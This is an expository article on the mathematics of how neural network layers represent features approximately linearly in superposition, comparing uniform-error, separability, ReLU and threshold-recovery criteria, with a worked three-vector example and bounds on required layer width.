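# Approximate linear representation of features in neural network activations: uniform error bounds and threshold recovery

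## Features, activations and readout vectors

A neural network represents a feature of its input approximately linearly when a single weighted sum of a layer's values estimates that feature with a small error. The feature might be that a sentence is a question, or that a square on a game board holds an opponent's piece. The topic is part of interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers represent, and much of its mathematics comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a long, mostly zero list of numbers from a short list of measurements. Errors arise because a layer can represent more features than it has neurons. Some guarantees put a fixed bound on the error of every estimate, while others ensure only that comparing the estimate with a threshold gives the correct yes-or-no answer.

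### Activation vectors and features

A layer with d neurons turns an input x into a list of d numbers. This list is the activation vector a(x), a point in d-dimensional space, and d is the layer's width.

A feature is a property of the input, written as a function f whose value on input x is f(x). A feature is Boolean if its value is always 0 or 1. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give examples such as whether a text has positive sentiment or is about dogs. The value depends only on the text, so a feature exists whether or not any network represents it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third but said they were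 not overly attached to it. The first, used here, is the broadest, and anyone who makes a claim with it has to specify the functions.

Whether a feature appears to be linearly represented can depend on the function f used to define it. OthelloGPT is a small language model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that linear classifiers identified black and white stones from its activations with only 62–75% accuracy. On the same network and boards, classifiers for "my" stones and "your" stones reached 99% at the fourth layer. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is well defined only relative to a model, a layer, a definition of the feature and a dataset.

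### The additive model

Number the features f₁ to f_m and collect their values on an input in a list b, so that b_j = f_j(x). In the additive model each active feature adds its own direction to the activation vector:

a(x) = b₁φ₁ + b₂φ₂ + … + b_mφ_m = Φb

Here φ_j is the feature vector of feature j, and Φ is the d × m matrix whose columns are the feature vectors. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) uses this form, and *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) adds a noise term to the sum. Only the step from b to a(x) is linear. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. For example, you can't tell whether a text is about dogs from a weighted sum of its letters.

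Any one text has only a few of the properties a text could have, so most entries of b are zero. The sparsity s is the largest number of features that may be active on one input.

Superposition means that m is greater than d. A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn superposition in training. They gave a network two dimensions to store five features of unequal importance. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features, as two pairs of opposite vectors, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon.

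For large models the evidence is less direct. Much of it comes from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, examined 40 released dictionaries with 4.5 to 85.3 times as many directions as dimensions. Whoever trains a dictionary chooses its size, so these ratios do not show how many features the model has. Chris Olah made a different kind of estimate in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). An autoencoder with 13 million features had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but the knowledge of the model, Claude, also extended to the city's small coffee shops. Olah inferred that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found.

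Some features do not fit the additive model, at least not as single directions. Lee and colleagues list days of the week, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle, and token position, which a type of recurrent network stores in concentric shells. These cases count against the strong hypothesis that networks represent *all* their features as directions, but how much they count is disputed. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that such circles can emerge when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional and linear. The mathematics of readouts does not depend on the strong hypothesis, only on a stated list of features for which a(x) = Φb is a good description.

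### Linear representation and linear accessibility

The additive model describes how features enter the activation vector, but not how to estimate them from it. A readout vector r_i for feature i is a list of d weights. Its inner product with the activation vector, r_i · a(x), estimates b_i, with a constant added if one is allowed. Garg and colleagues therefore split the usual hypothesis into two claims. *Linear representation* is the claim that a(x) = Φb. *Linear accessibility* is the claim that every feature has a readout vector whose inner product with a(x) is close to the feature's value.

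Earlier work often did not separate linear representation from linear readout. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues listed making features "linearly accessible" as a benefit of linear representations, because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step. In 2024, Olah wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that the 2022 definition had mixed up two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they add and scale. He suggested "almost linearly readable" as a possible further criterion and left open how to formalise it.

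A layer with a single neuron can satisfy the additive model exactly and determine every feature, even though one feature has no linear readout. Let two Boolean features b₁ and b₂ have feature vectors φ₁ = 1 and φ₂ = 2. The activation is b₁ + 2b₂, which takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the four possible inputs, so it determines both features. Feature 1 is active when the activation is 1 or 3 and inactive when it is 0 or 2. Reading feature 1 therefore requires checking whether the activation is odd, which no multiple of the activation does, with or without an added constant.

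Compressed sensing exploits this gap on a large scale. For a suitable Φ, we can recover every sufficiently sparse b exactly by searching for the b with the smallest total absolute value that fits the observed activation vector. This search is not a weighted sum, and Garg and colleagues prove that using only weighted sums requires a wider layer. Accessibility does not imply representation either, because a readout is unaffected by any component of a(x) perpendicular to it and can therefore work perfectly on a layer that is not additive.

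### Where a readout vector points

Hänni and colleagues note that when feature vectors are almost perpendicular, a feature can be read by taking the inner product of the activation with that feature's own vector. In general, a better readout vector may point in a different direction. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features in the plane, *cat* and *happy*, whose feature vectors are not perpendicular. Each feature's readout vector is perpendicular to the other's feature vector, so both readings are exact.

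For example, if φ_cat = (1, 0) and φ_happy = (0.6, 0.8), a text about a happy cat has the activation vector φ_cat + φ_happy = (1.6, 0.8). Using φ_cat as the readout gives 1.6 for *cat*, which is too high because φ_happy has a component of 0.6 along φ_cat. The readout r_cat = (1, −0.75), which points about 37 degrees away from φ_cat, gives the true value, 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.

The same bookkeeping works for any number of features. Stack the readout vectors as the rows of a matrix R and form the interference matrix M = RΦ. Its entry M_ij = r_i · φ_j says how much feature j adds to the reading of feature i when feature j is active at strength 1. Without a constant, the reading of feature i is

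r_i · a(x) = M_ii b_i + (the sum of M_ij b_j over all other features j)

The diagonal entry M_ii is the gain, which measures how strongly the readout responds to its own feature. The first term is the signal, and the remaining sum is the interference, which can be positive or negative. When φ_cat served as its own readout, the gain was 1, the signal was 1 and the interference was 0.6. Turning the readout vector removed the interference without changing the gain.

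If we add a third feature, *question*, with feature vector (0, −1), a question about a happy cat has the activation vector (1.6, −0.2), and r_cat gives 1.6 + 0.15 = 1.75. The signal is still 1 and *happy* still contributes nothing, but *question* contributes 0.75. Requiring unit gain and no response to *happy* already fixes both coordinates of r_cat, so it cannot also be chosen to cancel *question*.

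In superposition, where m is greater than d, the readings cannot all be exact if each feature can be active alone. Exact readings would require M to be the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m. But M is the product of an m × d and a d × m matrix, so its rank is at most d. Adding a constant to each reading does not help if an input with no active features is allowed, because the reading for that input is the constant itself, which must then be zero.

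The main papers write these objects in different letters:

| Object | Symbol | Hänni and colleagues | Garg and colleagues | Borobia and colleagues | Vompa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | m | m | m | F | m |
| Sparsity | s | s | k | s | k |
| Feature values | b | b | z | b | x |
| Feature matrix | Φ | Φ | A | Φ | A |
| Readout matrix | R | R | Bᵀ | G | Aᵀ |
| Interference matrix | M | RΦ | BᵀA | M | AᵀA |

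Neuroimaging researchers drew the distinction between feature vectors and readout vectors earlier. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe one sensor that records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and a second that records only the heartbeat. The weights (1, −1) recover the brain signal perfectly, but reading them as a map of the signal would wrongly place half of it at the second sensor. They call the feature vector a *pattern* and the readout vector a *filter*. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reproduces the problem in a two-dimensional simulation of concept activation vectors, which are directions that researchers fit to a network's activations to locate a concept.

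A feature vector and its readout can be almost perpendicular. Garg and colleagues start from nearly perpendicular unit vectors, each serving as its own readout. They then add a multiple of one fixed vector to every feature vector, and the same multiple of another fixed vector to every readout. The two fixed vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to all the original vectors, so M barely changes. If the multiple is 3, the cosine between a feature vector and its readout drops to about 0.1, and the cosine between any two feature vectors rises to about 0.9. Every vector also becomes more than three times as long. If no vector may be longer than 1, then as the error shrinks to zero, each readout must align with its own feature vector, and different feature vectors must become perpendicular.

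So the angles between feature vectors alone don't determine how well a linear readout can work. The construction also helps address a confusion about sparse autoencoders, which use one set of weights to detect a feature and another to add it back. Garg and colleagues see no need to ask which set holds the "true" direction, because a feature has both a readout vector and a feature vector.

### Who reads features this way

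In the simplest case, a linear probe, a researcher fits one weight vector to labelled activations and takes its inner product with new activations. The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder also takes an inner product for each feature, then sets small or negative results to zero, so Vompa classes it as a linear reader.

A neuron in the next layer also takes a weighted sum of the activations before it applies its nonlinear function, so its input weights can act as a readout vector. Hänni and colleagues build on this by having two neurons read two features, so that the layer's output encodes the logical AND of the pair.

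All these readouts use the same weights on every input, so they cannot adjust to whichever other features are active. Even when the entries in M are small, their effects can add up. If ten active features each add 0.1 to the reading of an eleventh that is absent, the reading is 1, just as if the feature were present. Vompa notes that absent features are more exposed to interference, because they can receive it from all s active features, whereas an active feature can receive it from at most s − 1. Anyone who relies on a probe, or wants to know what the next layer can compute, therefore needs a bound on the total interference.

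### Three vectors in the plane

The smallest symmetrical case of superposition in the plane has d = 2 and m = 3. The three feature vectors have length 1 and stand at 120 degrees to one another:

φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), φ₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Three unit feature vectors spaced 120° apart in the plane point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and every pair has inner product −1/2. Elhage and colleagues give this triangle as the best way to store three equally important, equally sparse features in two dimensions. If each feature vector is its own readout, the matrix M of inner products between readout vectors and feature vectors has ones on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else.

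With Boolean feature values, the activation vector is (1/2, √3/2) when only features 1 and 2 are active. The reading of feature 1 is the sum of a signal of 1 and an interference of −1/2, which is 1/2. The reading of feature 2 is also 1/2. Feature 3 is absent, so its reading is the sum of two interferences of −1/2, which is −1. If all three features are active, their vectors cancel and the activation vector is (0, 0), the same as when none is active, so no reader, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish those two inputs. With at most two active features, the seven possible inputs give seven different activation vectors, so a nonlinear reader could identify each input.

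Borobia and colleagues use the same triangle to show why interference figures mean little without the gain. Multiplying the three readouts by 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20 reduces the largest interference entry from 1/2 to 1/20 in absolute value, but it also reduces the gains to 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20. Rescaling each readout to a gain of 1 brings the 1/2 back.

The triangle also shows that the readout error depends on which inputs are admissible. If exactly one feature is active on every input, the readout (2/3)φ_i with a constant of 1/3 gives 1 for the active feature and 0 for the other two, so there is no error even though m is greater than d. If an input with no active features is also admissible, all three readings on that input are 1/3 instead of 0.

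## Stating the claim: uniform error, separability and thresholds

As the triangle showed, whether a readout is exact or off by 1/3 can depend on whether an empty input is admissible. So the claim that a layer represents a feature linearly can be checked only if it specifies how close the reading must come to the feature's value, and on which inputs. Hänni and colleagues give three definitions that specify these differently, and work on thresholds adds two more. In all five, X is the set of admissible inputs, and the reading of feature i is r_i · a(x), plus a constant c_i if the definition permits one.

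### Separability and uniform error

The weakest of the three definitions, and according to Hänni and colleagues the standard one, is linear separability. A Boolean feature f_i is linearly separable if there is a readout vector r_i such that, for every input x₀ in X without the feature and every input x₁ in X with it,

r_i · a(x₀) < r_i · a(x₁)

The same vector must work for all such pairs of inputs, but the difference between the two scores can be arbitrarily small.

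Uniform error is stricter. A layer represents the features f₁ to f_m with uniform error ε if there is a readout matrix R, with rows r₁ to r_m, such that for every feature i and every input x in X,

|r_i · a(x) − f_i(x)| < ε

The order of the quantifiers matters because R is fixed first, and the same R must then work for every feature on every input. Hänni and colleagues let r_i include a constant, which amounts to assuming that one of the layer's outputs never changes. Garg and colleagues use the same inequality without a constant and say that a readout "(ε, S)-recovers" a feature if the inequality holds for all inputs in S. Their main theorems also cover graded features, which can take any value between −1 and 1.

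For a Boolean feature, a picture connects the two definitions. Plot the score r_i · a(x) of every input on a line. The inputs without the feature form one cluster and the inputs with it form another. The feature is separable along r_i if the first cluster lies wholly below the second. For a small uniform error, both clusters must also be narrow compared with the gap between them. If the wider cluster has length w and the gap has length g, the best choice of scale and constant gives a largest error of

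ε = w / (2(w + g))

To see why, suppose we multiply all scores by a positive number α and add a constant. Inputs without the feature must then score between −ε and ε, and inputs with it between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Each range has width 2ε, so αw can be at most 2ε. The ranges are 1 − 2ε apart, so αg must be at least 1 − 2ε. At the smallest ε that satisfies both conditions, both are equalities, and adding them gives α = 1/(w + g).

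The error falls to 0 as the clusters shrink to points and rises to 1/2 as the gap closes. An example from Hänni and colleagues has no gap. The activation vectors fill a square with coordinates from −1 to 1, and the feature is active when the first coordinate is positive. The first coordinate perfectly separates active inputs from inactive ones. But two inputs just on either side of zero have almost the same score, while their true values are 0 and 1, so every linear reading is off by about 1/2 or more on at least one input.

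### Expected error after a ReLU

The third definition, which Hänni and colleagues find in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, puts a ReLU after the readout. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Write f(x) for the list of all m feature values. The layer represents the features ReLU-linearly with error ε if there is a matrix R such that

E ‖f(x) − ReLU(R a(x))‖ < ε

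where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length of the list of m errors and E is the average over inputs. So the bound applies to an average over inputs and to all features together, and negative interference on an absent feature costs nothing.

In the triangle, suppose each feature vector is its own readout. When only feature 1 is active, the readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is exact. The empty input is also read exactly. The error is therefore zero when at most one feature is active, whereas no linear reading without the ReLU has a uniform error below 1/6.

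Now suppose that 1% of inputs have two active features. On those inputs the ReLU turns the readings into 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so both active features are read at half their true value. The error vector has length √(1/4 + 1/4), about 0.71, but the average length over all inputs is only about 0.007.

Adding up errors across features can also rank two readouts in the opposite order from uniform error. Suppose that only one of 1,000 features is active, with value 1. A readout that is 0.1 too high on every feature has a Euclidean error of √10, about 3.2. A readout that returns 0 for every feature has a Euclidean error of only 1, even though it misses the active feature. The first readout has the lower uniform error, 0.1 compared with 1.

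### Threshold recovery, on every input or on most

Often it is enough to decide whether a Boolean feature is active, without estimating its value precisely. A readout r_i recovers feature i with threshold t_i if r_i · a(x) > t_i exactly when f_i(x) = 1. Garg and colleagues study this condition for every feature and every Boolean input with at most s active features. Because there are finitely many such inputs, a feature is separable if and only if some threshold recovers it on all of them. For a separable feature, the midpoint of the gap is one such threshold. A claim of threshold recovery for a particular network adds only the specific readout and threshold.

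Readings in superposition cannot all be exact, but Borobia and colleagues point out that the decisions can all be correct.

Either kind of guarantee can also hold on most inputs instead of all. Vompa bounds the probability that any reading is off by ε or more, and derives a condition under which a threshold finds exactly the active features. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies threshold decisions on random inputs, mainly for pairs of features. For each pair, a unit compares a weighted sum of the activations with a cut-off to detect whether both features are active.

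| | Every admissible input | All but a fraction δ of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Graded value | Every reading is within ε of the true value (Hänni and colleagues; Garg and colleagues) | Every reading is within ε, except on a fraction δ (Vompa) |
| Yes or no | The score exceeds the cut-off exactly when the feature is active (Garg and colleagues; Borobia and colleagues) | The same, except on a fraction δ (Vompa; Li and colleagues) |

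The expected error after a ReLU belongs in the right-hand column, because a small average leaves room for large errors on rare inputs.

The rows and columns are independent of each other. In the triangle with at most two active features, the plain inner product with cut-off 1/4 decides correctly on every input, as the readings below show. But if most inputs have two active features, all three readings are off by at least 1/2 on most inputs. Conversely, suppose that all three features are active on one input in a million and at most two are active on every other input. A linear readout can then be within 1/3 of the true value on all the other inputs. However, no cut-off is right on every input, because the input with all three features active has the same activation vector as the input with none.

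### What "most" can mean

With many features, "right on most inputs" could mean that a typical answer is right on most inputs, or that all the answers are right together on most inputs. In one of Li and colleagues' settings, about 10¹² features form about 6 × 10²³ pairs, and 1,024 features are active at once. On average, the answers for 427 of these pairs are wrong, a fraction of 7 × 10⁻²², so a randomly chosen answer is almost certainly right. Yet at least one answer is wrong on 85% of draws.

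The average number of wrong answers can also mislead in the other direction. In another setting, all 4,096 simulated draws had no errors, while the exact average was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ wrong answers per draw. The pairs share features, so one unusually large reading can make many answers wrong at once, and these rare draws dominate the average. Li and colleagues advise choosing the criterion by how the answers will be used. If a single error makes the whole batch worthless, the relevant number is the probability that every answer is right. If each wrong answer adds to the harm, it is the expected number of errors. If someone can choose inputs with knowledge of the feature vectors, the guarantee must hold for every input.

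The probability in Vompa's theorem is over a random draw of the feature matrix, the feature strengths and some noise, with the set of active features fixed beforehand. A trained network has only one feature matrix. We can still get a statement about single matrices if the failure probability is at most Δ for every set of active features and inputs arise independently of the matrix. The average matrix then fails on at most a fraction Δ of inputs, so at most a fraction √Δ of matrices can fail on more than a fraction √Δ of inputs. With Δ = 0.0001, at least 99% of random matrices work on at least 99% of inputs. This result applies to a trained matrix only if that matrix resembles a random one in the relevant respects.

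### Which criteria imply which

If the uniform error is below 1/2, a cut-off of 1/2 is correct on every input. The reading is less than ε, and so below 1/2, when the feature is absent, and more than 1 − ε, and so above 1/2, when it is present. By the same argument, if every active graded feature has a strength of at least α, a cut-off of α/2 is correct whenever ε is at most α/2. Vompa's condition is slightly weaker because it treats absent and active features separately. It guarantees that some cut-off works if the largest error on an absent feature is less than α minus the largest error on an active one.

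The converse fails because multiplying a readout and its cut-off by 100 changes no decision but can make the uniform error enormous. Rescaling can undo this. If the readout may include a constant, the smallest uniform error that rescaling can achieve is w/(2(w + g)), where w is the length of the wider cluster and g is the gap between the clusters. This is below 1/2 whenever there is any gap between two clusters of finite length. For a Boolean feature, "uniform error below 1/2" with no further number is therefore hardly stronger than separability. How far the error is below 1/2 is more informative, because it depends on the size of the gap relative to the wider cluster. Clusters of length 1 with a gap of 0.01 give an error of 0.495, while an error of 0.1 requires a gap four times as long as the wider cluster.

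If no linear score separates a feature's active inputs from its inactive ones across all inputs, applying a ReLU after the readout won't separate them either. Garg and colleagues observe that adding a constant and then applying an increasing function never reverses the order of two scores. So if the output is positive exactly when the feature is active, the original scores already had a valid cut-off. A ReLU can still improve the values, as it did for the triangle.

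A bound on the average error guarantees correct decisions on most inputs. Suppose the mean-square error of one feature's reading is v. Whenever the cut-off 1/2 gives the wrong decision, the reading is off by at least 1/2, so the squared error is at least 1/4. If this happens on a fraction p of inputs, v is at least p/4, so p is at most 4v. For several features, the fraction of inputs with any wrong decision is at most four times the sum of their mean-square errors. The ReLU definition gives a similar bound, because a single wrong decision gives the error list a length of at least 1/2. If the expected length is below ε, less than a fraction 2ε of inputs have any wrong decision. In the triangle with 1% of inputs having two active features, this bound is 1.4%. The true figure is 1%, because a reading of exactly 1/2 does not exceed the cut-off, so every input with two active features gives a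 wrong decision.

These bounds can hold for a rare feature even when the readout never detects it. If a feature is active on 1% of inputs, a readout that always returns 0 has a mean-square error of 0.01. The bound then allows wrong decisions on up to 4% of inputs. The readout is wrong on only 1%, but those are all the inputs where the feature is active. A useful claim about most inputs therefore gives separate error rates for inputs with and without the feature.

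An average over an unlimited supply of inputs cannot guarantee a result for every input. For a finite list of N equally weighted inputs, a mean-square error v below 1/(4N) ensures that every decision is correct, because the fraction of wrong decisions is then below 1/N and must be zero. With a million inputs, this condition requires v to be below 0.00000025.

### What a claim has to declare

Most theorems assume that every combination of up to s features can occur. Real text leaves out many combinations, and a smaller input set can lower the best achievable error but cannot raise it. It also matters whether a theorem assumes "at most s" or "exactly s" active features. Borobia and colleagues changed the main definition of their separability test from "exactly" to "at most", partly because the input sets then nest, so a feature that is separable with up to ten active features is also separable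 with up to nine. With "exactly", this would need a separate proof.

Separability on every input depends only on which combinations of features can occur and on the smallest strength an active feature can have. A guarantee on most inputs also depends on how often those combinations occur. Borobia and colleagues show that the expected squared error depends on how often, and how strongly, features are active together. Making a troublesome combination a thousand times rarer can greatly reduce this error, but it leaves separability on every input unchanged.

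A readout without a constant always gives 0 on an empty activation vector. Adding a constant allows a small error there in exchange for smaller errors elsewhere, which halves the best uniform error in the triangle.

For a Boolean feature, the values 0 and 1 fix the units of ε. A threshold has no such units, so its value is meaningful only for a particular readout. Graded features need an upper limit on their values for the error to have a uniform bound. In superposition some input has a nonzero error, and if the readout has no constant term, doubling all of that input's feature values doubles the error. Threshold recovery of graded features also needs a lower limit on the strength of an active feature. Borobia and colleagues explain that without one, an active feature can become so weak that its input is indistinguishable from one where the feature is absent, and no feature is separable at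 any sparsity.

Authors sometimes report how close each entry of the interference matrix M is to the corresponding entry of the identity matrix. If single-feature inputs are admissible and there is no constant, a uniform error ε implies that every entry of M is within ε of the identity. With a constant, the entries are only guaranteed to be within 2ε, because the constant itself can be almost ε in size.

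In the other direction, the bound weakens as the number of active features grows. If every entry is within μ of the identity, each active feature contributes an error of at most μ, so s active features contribute at most sμ. The error reaches sμ when their s entries in the same row all deviate by μ with the same sign. If μ = 0.05, a cut-off of 1/2 is guaranteed to give correct decisions with nine active features, where the error is at most 0.45, but not with ten. With 100 active features and μ = 0.02, the worst-case error is 2. If the signs are random, the typical error is nearer 0.2, because the sum of random contributions grows with the square root of their number. The same matrix can therefore have a large worst-case error and a small typical one, and a bound on its entries gives a bound on ε only if the number of active features is also bounded.

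### The three vectors, with numbers

The triangle is small enough that we can find the best uniform error exactly. Its feature vectors satisfy φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ = 0. By symmetry, we only need to consider feature 1, with any readout vector and any constant.

Start with at most one active feature. The activation vectors for the three single-feature inputs add up to zero, so their three readings add up to three times the constant, which is three times the reading of the empty input. The true values of feature 1 are 1, 0 and 0 on the single-feature inputs and 0 on the empty one. Subtract true values from readings and write e for the resulting errors:

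e({1}) + e({2}) + e({3}) − 3e(∅) = −1

If no error exceeds ε in size, the left-hand side is at most 6ε in size, so ε is at least 1/6. The readout (2/3)φ₁ with constant 1/6 achieves ε = 1/6. It gives 5/6 when feature 1 is active, −1/6 when feature 2 or 3 is active, and 1/6 on the empty input.

With at most two active features, the three pairs supply a stronger constraint. Their activation vectors are −φ₃, −φ₂ and −φ₁, which also add up to zero, but feature 1 is active in two of the pairs:

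e({1,2}) + e({1,3}) + e({2,3}) − 3e(∅) = −2

So 6ε is at least 2, and ε is at least 1/3. The same readout vector achieves this bound when the constant is 1/3. The reading is then exact on the single-feature inputs, 2/3 on the two pairs that contain feature 1, −1/3 on the pair that doesn't, and 1/3 on the empty input.

Without a constant, the readout has no error on the empty input, and only three terms remain on the left of each equation. The smallest possible errors double to 1/3 and 2/3. So with up to two active features, no readout without a constant has an error below 1/2, and the argument for a cut-off of 1/2 no longer applies.

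A threshold on the plain inner product with φ₁ still detects feature 1. The inner product is 1 when feature 1 is active alone and 1/2 when it is active with one other feature. When feature 1 is absent, the inner product is 0, −1/2 or −1, depending on whether none, one or both of the others are active. Every cut-off from 0 up to, but not including, 1/2 classifies all seven inputs correctly, and 1/4 is in the middle of this range. The uniform error of the inner product is 1, because on the pair {2,3} it gives −1 instead of 0. The wider cluster runs from −1 to 0 and the gap from 0 to 1/2, so the cluster formula gives a best error along this direction of 1/(2 × 1.5) = 1/3, which agrees with the earlier result.

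If all three features can be active together, the uniform error is at least 1/2, because the input with all three active has the same activation vector as the input with none active. A readout that always returns 1/2, whatever the activations, has an error of exactly 1/2.

| Features active at once, at most | Best uniform error without a constant | Best uniform error with a constant | Constant to add to (2/3)φ_i | φ_i with cut-off 1/4 |
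|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | Right on every input |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Right on every input |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Wrong when all three are active |

In the last row, the guarantee for every input is useless, but the readout (2/3)φ₁ with constant 1/2 is still close on most inputs. It is off by 1/6 on six of the eight and by 1/2 on the other two. If all eight are equally likely, the mean-square error v is 1/12. The bound 4v then allows wrong decisions on up to a third of the inputs, while the cut-off 1/2 actually gives a wrong decision on one of the eight.

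### Why Hänni and colleagues chose the strict criterion

Hänni and colleagues wanted a definition suited to networks that compute with their features, and separability was too weak. It allows an arbitrarily small gap between the values read off when a feature is present and when it is absent, so the next layer may be unable to combine two separable features into a new one. They also describe uniform error as stricter than the ReLU definition, because it requires a small error for each feature on every data point, while the ReLU definition limits only the expected total error.

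A ReLU removes negative interference, but it leaves the small positive errors that also occur in a network whose errors stay within ε. Because of this choice, they also suggest trying sparse autoencoders whose activation functions set every reading of size ε or less to zero, and they cite early results with such functions as suggestive support.

Their reason for rejecting separability is a good argument for requiring a gap of known size, but a weaker one for requiring that gap on every input. Their own results do not always meet that standard, since their theorem on deep networks guarantees a small error for all but a negligible fraction of the sparse inputs. They also present the definition as provisional, writing that new experiments or theoretical arguments could give reason to revise it and that a complete account of how a network works might have to include some features that are not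 linear at all.

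## How wide a layer must be for a uniform error bound

The width needed for a uniform error bound depends mostly on how many features are active at once. Garg and colleagues study the smallest width d at which some feature matrix Φ and readout matrix R achieve a uniform error of ε on every input with at most s active features. Feature values lie between −1 and 1, and the readings include no constant term. For a fixed ε, a width of order s² log m is enough, and a width of order (s²/log s) log(m/s) is necessary. So the number of features m can grow exponentially with the width, but doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the required width.

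### Almost perpendicular vectors

The proof that s² log m neurons are enough uses a random vector for each feature. Each of the vector's d entries is +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen by a separate coin toss, and the same vector is also the feature's readout. Every vector has length 1, so every gain is 1 and the only errors come from interference between features. The coherence μ is the largest absolute value of the inner product between two different vectors.

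The inner product of two such vectors is a sum of d random signs, divided by d, and most of the signs cancel. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers, the probability that the inner product reaches μ in size is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs of features, and the probability that at least one pair fails is no larger than the sum of the pairs' separate probabilities (the union bound). That sum is below m² exp(−dμ²/2), which equals a chosen failure probability δ when

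d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

With s active features, the interference in any reading is then at most sμ, as shown earlier. Setting μ = ε/s keeps the error below ε and gives a width of

d = (2s²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

which is of order s² log m / ε². The coin tosses serve only to prove that good vectors exist. Once someone has drawn a matrix with coherence below ε/s, the error bound holds on every admissible input, with no probability left in it.

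Nelson, Nguyễn and Woodruff (2012), in *On Deterministic Sketching and Streaming for Sparse Recovery and Norm Estimation*, use the same readout to estimate the entries of a long list from a short summary of it. Each reading is off by at most μ times the sum of the absolute values of all the other features, a bound that does not include s. The bound is therefore the same whether the other features are a hundred at strength 0.05 or five at strength 1.

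For a million features and a failure probability of 1%, the required width depends on how many features are active and how much error is acceptable. If at most five are active and an error of 0.4 is acceptable, μ must be 0.08 and the formula gives about 10,000 neurons, a hundredth of the number of features. If up to ten are active and the error must stay below 0.1, μ must be 0.01 and the formula gives about 645,000 neurons, only about a third fewer than the million that could represent every feature exactly.

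The exponential growth only helps when the layer is wide enough. With five active features and an error of 0.4, the formula guarantees fewer features than neurons below a width of about 7,000, so using one neuron per feature would do better. Doubling the width from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the guaranteed number of features from a million to about ten trillion.

### Fewer neurons with polynomials

The figure of 645,000 neurons comes from the proof that uses random vectors, and a more careful choice of vectors needs far fewer. Nelson and colleagues describe one based on Reed–Solomon codes, a family of error-correcting codes. It divides d = q² neurons, where q is a prime number, into q blocks of q neurons each. Each feature has its own polynomial p of degree at most D, with whole-number coefficients and arithmetic modulo q. In block x, the feature's vector has the entry 1/√q at position p(x)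 and zeros everywhere else.

Each vector has q nonzero entries, so its length is 1. Two different polynomials of degree at most D agree on at most D of the q points. Two different vectors therefore share at most D nonzero positions, and their inner product is at most D/q. There are q^(D+1) such polynomials, so there are q^(D+1) vectors.

With q = 211 and D = 2, this gives 9.4 million vectors with a coherence of at most 2/211, or 0.0095. That is low enough for ten active features and an error of 0.1, with a width of 211² = 44,521 instead of 645,000. For five active features and an error of 0.4, q = 41 and D = 3 give 2.8 million vectors in only 1,681 neurons. Random vectors need fewer neurons once m is large enough, because at a fixed coherence the polynomial width grows roughly with the square of log m. Nelson and colleagues find the polynomials better only when the required coherence is very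 small for the given m.

### The rank-trace floor

When m exceeds d, no choice of vectors removes the interference, and a short calculation gives a minimum. The interference matrix M = RΦ has rank at most d. For any matrix of rank at most d, the square of the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is at most d times the sum of all the squared entries. If every gain is 1, the trace is m, and the diagonal contributes m to the sum of squares. So

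m² ≤ d (m + the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries)

and the off-diagonal squares add up to at least m(m − d)/d. There are m(m − 1) of these entries, so at least one of them has an absolute value of at least

ρ = √((m − d)/(d(m − 1)))

This is the rank-trace lower bound of Borobia and colleagues, stated for the largest entry. When features far outnumber neurons, ρ is close to 1/√d, or about 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. The Welch bound of 1974 is the special case in which unit-length feature vectors serve as their own readouts. The rank-trace bound also covers readouts that point in different directions from the feature vectors.

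Some arrangements reach the floor only on average. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the regular pentagon, which has five unit feature vectors in the plane. The squared inner products add up to 7.5, exactly the minimum for m = 5 and d = 2. But the individual inner products are 0.31 and −0.81, so the worst pairs exceed the floor of ρ = 0.61 in absolute value. In the triangle, every inner product is −1/2 and ρ is 1/2, so every pair is exactly at the floor. How close a given Φ can come on average depends on how evenly a quantity called leverage is spread over its features.

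The floor applies only when the gains are 1. The triangle's shrunken readouts, described earlier, had a largest interference entry of 1/20, a tenth of the supposed minimum of 1/2, until rescaling restored the gains. The floor therefore limits the ratio of interference to gain. Borobia and colleagues found that a gradient-based optimiser similarly shrank the gains when they were unconstrained.

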